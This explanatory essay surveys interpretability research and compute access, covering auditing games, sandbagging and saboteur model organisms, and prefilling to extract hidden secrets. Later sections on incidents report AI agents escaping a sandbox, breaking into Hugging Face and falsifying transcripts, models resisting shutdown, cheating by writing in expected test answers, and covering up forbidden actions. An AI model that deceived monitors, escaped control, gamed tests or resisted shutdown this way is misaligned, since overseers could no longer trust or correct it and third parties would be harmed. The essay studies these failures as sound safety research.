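A researcher writes the experiment in nearly ordinary code, using a companion program called NNsight. In one example from the paper, the code gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the prompt "The truth is the", sets three neurons in a middle layer to 10, and requests the next word. The change reverses the meaning of the model's output, for instance producing "lie" instead of "truth".

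Before running this code, NNsight records the steps as an *intervention graph*, a map of which calculation feeds into which. The model's own calculation is also a graph, and the researcher's graph connects to it by reading values out of the model and writing changed values back in. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher can't change a neuron using a value the model computes after that neuron.

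NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. If the model is spread over several groups of GPUs, each group gets the whole graph and applies it to its own slice of the model. The server runs the model with the researcher's steps inserted and sends back only the values the researcher marked for saving. Other people's graphs run on the same loaded copy, whereas on an ordinary supercomputer each person would have needed a separate one.

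In *eDIF*, a German-led group (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether others could set this up by running a European version at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences from 12 May to 25 June 2025. Sixteen researchers from seven countries used its eight 48-gigabyte GPUs to study models of up to 70 billion parameters. The GPUs would have cost about $38,000 at the price Khandelwal and colleagues give for that GPU model.

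Usage climbed to more than 700 requests in a day, and participants rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. They mostly complained that large sets of activations took a long time to download, models sometimes froze, and some crashed when spread over several GPUs. Two models couldn't share a GPU, so memory went unused. The 70-billion-parameter model took up five of the eight GPUs.

Heithoff and colleagues chose the 16 from 29 applicants, partly for their expertise and partly because their experiments would fit the hardware. They had no comparison group and didn't measure what anyone discovered, so the pilot provides no evidence on how much such a service improves research. It is good evidence that a small university can host one cheaply.

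It also does not show that a small university could host today's best open models. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American one, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 2.2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 46 of the Ansbach GPUs, and experiments would need more. Compressing the parameters would reduce that, but a national facility is a more plausible host than a single department.

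Companies can also save outsiders some compute by releasing trained tools. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 is a collection of trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and related tools for the open-weight Gemma 3 models. Training an SAE for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, and groups that use the collection don't have to repeat that training. The drawback is that the company then chooses both the models and the method that much academic work will start from.

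### What open-weight models can replace

How much universities lose by working on open-weight models depends partly on how capable those models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before. The open-weight model Ergo, which scored 323, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

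The lag grows every day until the next open release, and was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers may tune open models to the public tests, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached the same scores sooner with unreleased models.

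Even a lag of ten months is short for academic research, where a single project can take longer. A university with the hardware can now study a model about as capable as the best public ones were at the start of September. Most papers in the 2024 count used far weaker models, a choice that a lack of good open models no longer justifies. For a general question, such as how a capable model represents the fact that it is being tested, an open model may be nearly as useful as a closed one. But to study a particular product, such as why some of OpenAI's Codex models resisted being shut down, outsiders still need the company to give them access.

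Open weights also don't show how a model was trained. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) separates open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Kimi, Llama and DeepSeek are open-weight. EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Marin are open-source. Nvidia's Nemotron falls between the two groups because the company releases much of the data but not all. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

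Intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, help researchers find out when a mechanism forms. Pythia has unusually many of them. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how the parts of a model that handle ambiguous words develop, lists Pythia sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, with 154 checkpoints each. EleutherAI and its collaborators also repeated the training from different random starting points, so researchers can check whether a mechanism appears every time or only by chance. *Start Making Sense(s)* ran some of its models on a laptop. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses both Pythia and a remake of GPT-2 that has its own checkpoints and repeated runs.

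These releases are close to ideal for reverse engineering, except that the models are small and old. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, and the developers never gave Pythia the later training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Pythia therefore has no transcripts of a model's attempts at tasks during training, which Nanda and colleagues think gave Lindsey's team at Anthropic a big advantage. Newer open-source models do get this later training. With the full code and data, a university could repeat it and record its own transcripts, though for anything beyond a small model it would again need far more than four GPUs.

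## Controlled experiments on access and methods

Counts of papers and GPUs show what universities lack, but these counts don't measure how much research universities lose as a result. A direct test would give the same interpretability project to a company team, a university group and a nonprofit and compare their findings, but nobody has run one. Researchers have instead varied what investigators can see and which tools they can use. If tools that need little compute work as well as those that need a lot, outsiders lose less by having few GPUs. If investigators fail without a model's weights or training data, access matters more than team size.

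Nearly all these experiments use *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a hidden fault or secret. Since the researchers know what is hidden, they can score anyone who tries to find it.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model organism and a second team investigates it without knowing what the fault is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed such games in 2025 to check whether audits work. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from its *reward model*, the automated system that grades a language model's answers during training. They planted the objective using synthetic documents (invented texts about the behaviour) and trained the model to conceal it.

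*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. Their tools included sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which SAE features were active.

Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the auditors also had an easier way to find the objective, because a small fraction of the dataset they received consisted of the documents that planted it. These documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to a fancy search of the data. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this would work on a real model. A developer who gives a model a bad goal by accident is unlikely to have documents describing it. They still think the game taught the field something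 about finding hidden goals.

Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic avoided both problems by giving the same game to an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It won only 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

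Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. The rerun therefore supports the objection, but the SAEs were still relevant. It also suggests that white-box access and training data were both useful, and outsiders have neither for a closed model. Running more agents raised the win rate from 13% to 42%, so money for computing also helps once an auditor has that access. However, Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, which may have inflated both rates. The agent also lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, so the tools that helped it most may not be the most helpful to people.

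*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models as decoys, so it could test whether auditors would accuse a harmless model, which Marks and colleagues' game didn't. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Three or four auditors then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, prompting and using probes, and a further 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

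The auditors couldn't reliably distinguish the sandbagging models, which hid an ability, from the harmless decoys, though they did somewhat better when they could train the models. Black-box methods were the most misleading. Probes were more informative but produced false positives. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the decoys too, which made it less useful for detecting sandbagging than for removing it.

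Permission to change the weights was therefore the most useful thing the auditors had. Outsiders studying a closed model can do this only if the company lets them. Taylor and colleagues had one team of auditors, so they can't say how much a larger or more skilled team would have gained.

Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent apply the audit's methods to models that might be sabotaging the company. The pair identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models. The saboteurs were easy to catch because the researchers had not trained them to hide the sabotage. But nobody could have tested this audit without Anthropic's help.

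### Asking the model or looking inside it

White-box access is most valuable if it reveals things that conversation can't. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with three kinds of secret. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. All three kinds of model usually denied knowing the secret when asked. A smaller language model acted as auditor, using one technique at a time.

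The best technique was *prefilling*, a black-box method in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. In a variant, the model writes the user's side of the conversation. When the auditor asked the models direct questions, these two techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Nearly every technique failed on the secret word.

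SAEs did less well than prefilling, as did the *logit lens*, which uses a model's middle layers to estimate the word it will output next. Both generally beat a baseline in which the auditor saw only the question and answer. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations contain little trace of the secret.

Some of these black-box techniques still need special permission. For example, the standard interfaces that companies sell don't let users have the model complete a half-written user message. Companies could offer this feature to auditors without sharing any weights, so they would give up little by doing so.

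Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They implanted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on documents that described it and others on conversations that displayed it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

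| Tools available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with the second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

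White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. On the document-trained models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. No tool of either kind added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

The second AI model made such a difference because the agent used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the output of white-box tools needed several rounds of filtering before the agent could use it. They refined the tools with quick checks on 12 of the models before starting full runs. A university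 group could do this sort of work, but it needs patient engineering that may not lead to a paper.

The models in both studies may simply have been easy to question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by controlling how truthfully each model explained itself. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, trained 720 2-billion-parameter models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false one, and a third had no training in giving reasons. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict the others.

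| What the investigator saw besides the ten decisions | No trained reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP, a refinement of gradient attribution | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE entries | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

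*Gradient attribution* estimates how much a small change to each part of the input would shift the model's answer. It was the only white-box approach that reliably helped, usually by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Asking the model for its reasons worked at least as well when those reasons were true, but worse than no extra help when they were false.

Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. In a subset of the models, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most 2.3% of the variation in scores from SAEs or the logit lens. Logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact the text was about, whether or not the model used it.

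This is good evidence that weights are worth having even without much compute, because gradient attribution needs the weights but no separately trained tool. But the benefit is modest. A simple program given only the ten decisions, but designed for rules that are decision trees, scored between 76.3% and 78.5%. Knowing what kind of rule to look for helped nearly as much as seeing inside the model, and auditors of a real model wouldn't know the kind of rule either.

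More effort with the same tools added little. An AI coding agent spent 25.5 hours and about $600 trying 78 variations. It improved on RelP by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error, and found no new source of information. Zhong and colleagues think larger gains may need substantially new methods. If so, adding auditors would help less than funding people to invent methods, which companies tend to neglect, according to economic theory. Barez and colleagues are also unsure whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

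### Expensive tools against cheap ones

SAEs take far more compute to train than probes, so they are a useful test of whether more compute leads to better interpretability. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team expected a probe built from SAE entries to handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than an ordinary probe, because it would be easier to interpret. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was largely false. SAEs also performed poorly at *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The team concluded that researchers who know what they are looking for are better off collecting examples of it than using SAEs, and it cut back its work on them.

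Nanda and colleagues mention one partial exception. In another group's tests, SAEs seemed to make better detectors of personal information, though they made worse ones on English-only data.

University and mixed groups have also had disappointing results with SAEs when comparing them with simple tools other than probes. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, gradient methods scored above 0.79 and SAEs about 0.5 at separating facts that belonged to the rule from those that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cywiński and colleagues found that lists of individual words helped their auditor more than written descriptions of SAE entries. Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from SAEs that they left them out of their main results. None of these experiments repeats Google DeepMind's comparison with probes, but they support its broader point that a tool that takes more resources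 isn't necessarily better.

Someone using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for, a limitation that SAEs were meant to overcome. Nanda and colleagues still regard SAEs as powerful for discovering things that nobody thought of, including the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' game. Audits ought to require this kind of discovery, so the weak results of SAEs in later audits are more worrying than probes outperforming them.

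The investigators were partly to blame. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE entries pointed to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. With one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using SAEs. Two of the black-box tools did better, at 15 of 16.

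The groups outside Google DeepMind mostly used ready-made SAEs. Cywiński and colleagues chose models that already had public SAEs, the Carnegie Mellon group used Google DeepMind's, and Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's. The results are therefore better evidence about what companies should provide than about what universities can afford. If simple methods keep performing better, a company would probably help outsiders more by offering prefilling, permission to train its models or temporary access to weights than by putting the same effort into another collection of SAEs.

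### How the model organisms affect the results

The results of all these comparisons depend on how researchers train the model organisms. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues found white-box tools unrealistically effective on the model with the secret word, because narrow training had biased its activations towards the secret. They retrained the model with ten times as much unrelated chat data as secret-related data, and the white-box tools' advantage shrank.

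Szablewski and colleagues, working mainly at the London research programme LASR Labs, trained 61 models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and two base models. Within each set of models that shared a quirk, they tried to match how often the models displayed it. The quirk was still far easier to find with white-box tools in some models than in others, and the ranking of training methods by ease of detection changed from quirk to quirk. Mixing in unrelated training data didn't reliably make a quirk harder to find.

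Working the quirk into the model's ordinary training often made it harder to find, as did training a different base model on a quirky model's answers. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average success fell from 41.1% on the original models to 16.3% on the new ones. A fault that arises in ordinary training may therefore be harder to find than most benchmarks suggest.

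The tools generally worked best when they could compare a quirky model with the model it started from. Szablewski and colleagues warn that many frontier models have no natural counterpart. A company can at least try its own earlier checkpoints, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model. Companies would lose this advantage if they released those checkpoints.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with the Carnegie Mellon results too. Wang and colleagues, at Northeastern University, retested 80 of those models and found that the original training had damaged them. On ordinary questions, the models reached 85.7% of the base model's score for chat quality and 46.7% of its score for how natural their written reasoning looked. The team then retrained the models by a gentler method. The more general ability a model regained, the more the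 logit lens tended to improve at recovering its hidden rule. The damage may therefore have made the logit lens look less useful than it is, although this is only a correlation.

The Northeastern group also audited 163 models of its own, each with a planted bias about a patient's race, sex or age in medical questions. All three white-box tools helped to uncover the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. Questioning alone worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. A single average for all white-box tools would have hidden most of these differences. An outside auditor who can only chat with a model may do well on one fault and badly on another, and can't know in advance which to expect.

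The Northeastern and LASR studies used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough for many university groups to work with easily. Szablewski and colleagues could work a quirk into ordinary training because Ai2 had published the data and training pipeline for its OLMo model. But they only had enough compute to check one of the three quirks for chance effects from the order of the training data. Universities are well placed to find out when an interpretability tool gives misleading results, and they have no product that depends on the answer.

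It is much harder for them to find out which model organisms resemble a frontier model with a fault that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which training method produces the closest match, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. A better answer would require examples of real faults in frontier models and records of the training that produced them, and companies hold most of both.

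## Case histories from inside the AI companies

AI companies have published some of the real cases that model organisms imitate. In 2025 Anthropic audited a model that recognised its tests. Google DeepMind cut back a large research programme and explained why, and OpenAI trained small models that are easier to analyse. In December 2026 Anthropic announced that its priorities had shifted over the previous year. Most of these accounts come from the people who did the work, and a company can choose not to publish a case that went badly, so the cases are better evidence of what a company's researchers can do than of what they usually achieve.

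### Auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tests a model's alignment partly by inventing situations in which it could misbehave. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes one in which a series of emails tempted the model to commit blackmail. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so the 0% blackmail rate Anthropic measured was a poor guide to how Sonnet 4.5 would treat real users.

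Better test data often fixes this kind of problem, but Nanda and colleagues think it is a weak remedy here because it is very hard to write scenarios realistic enough to fool a model that is good at spotting tests. Anthropic changed the model's activations instead.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that one layer of the model produces only three numbers (a real layer produces thousands). A prompt that suggests a test gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), and a similar prompt that suggests real use gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.6). Subtracting the second list from the first gives the steering vector *v* = (0.6, 0, −0.2). While the model works through a test scenario, the researchers replace its activations *h* with

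*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

where α sets the strength. If *h* is (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and α is 1, the new activations are (0.2, 0.5, 0.5). Scored against *v* in the way a probe would score them, they fall from 0.42 to 0.02. The layer now carries almost no sign of a test, and the second number, which had nothing to do with testing, is unchanged.

The two prompts may differ in more than one way, which would confound the result. If the prompt that suggests a test also sounds more cautious, *v* contains some caution, and subtracting it could make any model behave worse. Part of the roughly 8% of misaligned behaviour that appeared after steering would then come from Anthropic removing caution. One check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length and see whether misbehaviour rises just as much. Another is to see whether the model stops mentioning tests. According to Transformer, it mentioned them much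 less after steering, so the intervention did reduce test awareness, though it may also have had other effects.

The 8% could also be too low, since Nanda and colleagues say that steering only partly solved the problem. The safest conclusion is that the 0% was wrong, not that 8% is the model's true rate of misalignment. Transformer reports that Sonnet 4.5 was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models even with its test awareness suppressed. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, doubted that test awareness was the main reason for the better scores. The model had also improved on the tests that gave it no context to distinguish them from ordinary use.

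Fortune (2025) reported that evaluators from two outside organisations worked alongside Anthropic's on safety testing before the model's release. But steering requires access to the model's activations, which only Anthropic had at that stage. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the technical report that accompanied the model, includes about 25 pages on white-box work. Besides suppressing test awareness, the researchers traced how the model's internal representations had changed during training, which requires copies of the model from earlier in training as well as the finished one.

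Compute was much less of an obstacle. Anyone who can run a model can subtract a vector made from two prompts, and Nanda and colleagues point to researchers who trained test awareness into open models to study it. A university could have developed this method, but it could not have applied it to Sonnet 4.5 in the weeks when the result could still affect the release. In principle, a company could narrow that gap by letting outsiders submit steering vectors and see the resulting behaviour without giving them the weights, much as the National Deep Inference Fabric does for open models.

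Compute matters more for Anthropic's newer audit tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of two language models, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

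Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. That partly answers the complaint that auditors in the original auditing game could search the data.

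The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings by other methods. Training two copies of a frontier model is well beyond a university's means, even if the university had the weights. But Anthropic has released the training code and finished versions for popular open models, so outsiders can study where the descriptions are wrong.

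### Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders

Access and compute helped Google DeepMind's interpretability team much less when it took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2023 an Anthropic paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, had made SAEs look like a possible way to read any activation in a model. Members of the DeepMind team later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that in the six months after the Anthropic paper, they learned little about whether SAEs could do this.

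They blame the way they measured progress. The team looked for SAE designs that lost less information for a given number of non-zero entries. One such measure is the loss recovered. The researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting text:

loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ₛ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Here *L* is the model's normal prediction error, *L*₀ is its error when the researchers delete the layer's activations, and *L*ₛ is its error when they replace those activations with the SAE's reconstruction. In a made-up example where *L* = 2, *L*₀ = 6 and *L*ₛ = 2.4, the SAE recovers 90%. A better SAE that lowers *L*ₛ to 2.2 recovers 95%.

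The team found designs that raised such scores, but could not tell how useful the gain was. A perfect score would have been very valuable but was never realistic, and nobody knew how small the remaining error had to be before the entries became a sound basis for explaining the model, or what a researcher could do at 95% that was impossible at 90%. The team learned far more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. SAEs mostly did disappointingly on these, except at discovering unexpected things, such as a model's internal record of whether it can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

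The DeepMind team had frontier models, plenty of compute and skilled staff, but it didn't realise it was measuring the wrong thing until it ran comparisons with probes. These comparisons took little compute relative to training the SAEs, and a university group with access to trained SAEs could have run many of them. This is a reason to have outsiders test a company's favourite method before the company has spent a year on it.

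A company team can, however, stop working on an approach that disappoints it. Nanda and colleagues cut back their SAE research because it no longer seemed to justify the field's investment, and they published their reasons, which saved others some of the same trouble. A doctoral student three years into a thesis on SAEs would probably find it harder to change direction. Academics are also rewarded for being first with a discovery, which gives them little reason to announce that an approach has disappointed them.

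The change of direction that the team announced in December 2025 went beyond SAEs. The team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, and its members list several obstacles. Concepts overlap within a layer and may also be spread over several layers. SAEs leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When a researcher disables one component to see what it does, other components may compensate, so the experiment understates the first one's importance. Modern systems are also harder to explain because they write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools. Each word a model writes becomes input to its next calculation, so a perfect account of one calculation would explain only a small part of what the system did.

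The problems with SAEs are evidence against one method, not against ambitious work in general, though self-repair and long chains of reasoning would complicate almost any method. Nanda and colleagues allow that ambitious approaches might succeed with more time and money, and they call reverse engineering one bet among several. Their preferences about timing also matter. They want research to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value results that would arrive in time if human-level AI came within two to five. They would want frequent feedback even on a longer schedule, but someone who expected to have thirty years might reasonably be more patient with an approach after one disappointing year.

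### OpenAI's sparse models

A small team at OpenAI kept the ambitious goal but changed the kind of network it tried to explain. In an ordinary network nearly every parameter is non-zero, so each neuron is connected to many others and any behaviour may depend on small contributions from across the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) train models with very few connections. After each training update, they keep the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, so the model has to learn tasks using only the connections that remain.

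To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues picked a narrow task, such as closing a string in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They then removed as much of the network as they could while the model still did the task. They did this for sparse models and for ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller.

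They also tried removing only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. So the circuit was enough to do the task, and the model needed it. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so the size of "the circuit for a task" depends on how much error the researcher will accept.

The best-known circuit from 2022 is the part of a language model that finishes a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its attention heads have over 1,500 channels between them, about 250 times as many as the half a dozen channels and neurons in a sparse circuit. That ratio overstates the new method's advantage, because the two circuits perform different tasks in different models and the researchers drew their boundaries differently. The 16-fold figure is a fairer comparison because it avoids these differences.

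The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a single weight has a meaning that people can state. It covers OpenAI's sparse model for computer code, another researcher's matched pair of sparse and ordinary models, and a small Pythia model for comparison. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed the test, far more than in the ordinary models. The same weight can belong to many circuits and play a different part in each, which complicates interpretation.

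These results are about models that nobody would use as a product. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to build at the frontier. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect their sparse models to existing ordinary ones with *bridges*, simple conversions between the two models' activations. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a calculation can start in one model, switch to the other partway through and still predict text well. If this worked on a large model, researchers could study a mechanism in the sparse version and apply what they learned to the original. They would still have to show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

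According to the economic arguments, this research belongs in a university, because the models are small, the payoff is distant and rivals can use whatever OpenAI publishes. There are several plausible explanations for why a company did it anyway. Sparse models need more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, and a method like this takes many training runs to get right, so a company could try it more readily than a university could. Managers may also leave researchers alone while a project is far from a product, as Aghion and colleagues' model predicts. Or the company may have employed people who believed in the idea and let them work on it, partly because interesting research attracts staff.

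We can't tell from the published work which of these mattered most. Universities would need help to take over such research if it was the compute, but they could do it now on small models if it was the people. University hardware can train the smallest ordinary models in days, so it could also train the smallest sparse models, even if they took many times more compute. The case at least shows that companies don't always stick to pragmatic work and leave ambitious work to others.

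### OpenAI's breach and its talks with Goodfire

A company's response when a model causes real damage is a harder test of its advantages. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that their main evidence was the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning.

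The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. METR found small, successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed. White-box evidence ought to be most useful when transcripts may be falsified. But METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and Henry found that OpenAI's 51-page report doesn't either. METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

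A count of words in two reports can't rule out interpretability work that neither report mentions. Still, the case tempers the lesson of the Sonnet audit by showing that a company's access to its own models is an advantage only if it keeps the model available and has tools that work on the problem. As Henry points out, the available tools were probably inadequate, since Nanda and colleagues had said that most of them struggle with agents and long chains of reasoning. White-box tools also may not have been what OpenAI lacked most. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

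OpenAI looked for interpretability expertise outside the company. The Information reported in November that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken several times with the startup Goodfire while OpenAI staff were trying to understand the summer's breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* says the talks covered a partnership as well as a purchase. The headline of the November report valued the possible acquisition at more than $5 billion. *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire* (Seyfferth, 2026) repeats that figure but cites The Information, so the figure has a single source.

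If the figure is right, the situation has changed since Delaney and colleagues reviewed papers up to mid-2024 and found no strong commercial motive for interpretability. A company that has had a public breach has an obvious motive. The talks also suggest that a company can own frontier models and employ a good team and still lack expertise it wants. But a buyer may be paying for staff or products, or to stop an Anthropic-backed firm from helping Anthropic, so the price is a poor measure of the science's value.

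Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher whose work is ambitious. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field gave up on reading individual neurons too early. The usual explanation for confusing neurons is that a network short of space packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which is the problem SAEs were meant to solve. Cammarata went back to the image model that had helped persuade the field of this explanation. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

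In an informal essay, Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in language models of up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. Interpreting individual neurons also doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce a behaviour. If the hypothesis holds up, though, Google DeepMind's disappointment with SAEs would be evidence against an unnecessary intermediate step, and ambitious reverse engineering that works directly with neurons would still be largely untried. Outsiders could do this work too, since anyone with an open model can read its neurons without first training an SAE.

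On 16 November, the day that Seyfferth covered the talks, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its independent assessors. A firm that might sell itself to a company has a reason not to embarrass it. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which suggests that it had seen the problem, but disclosure doesn't remove the incentive. A purchase would also have turned an outside group that works on several developers' models into one developer's in-house team. OpenAI would have gained expertise, but the field could have lost some independent scrutiny.

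### Anthropic's change of priorities

In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey said Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its priorities substantially over the previous year, away from full explanation and towards work meant to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may stop being enough, because black-box monitoring catches a bad plan only if the model writes it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore wants to improve and deploy white-box monitoring.

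Almost no one except the company that runs a closed model can monitor it this way. A monitor has to read activations while the model is running, possibly across millions of conversations, without slowing the service much. Outsiders can invent monitors and try to defeat them on open models, but they can't find out how often a monitor raises false alarms on a closed model's real users unless the company tells them.

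Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey thinks interpretability is a natural way to work out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation led it to act. The team has put a lot of effort into this work and has published accounts of several cybersecurity incidents and of one that occurred during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

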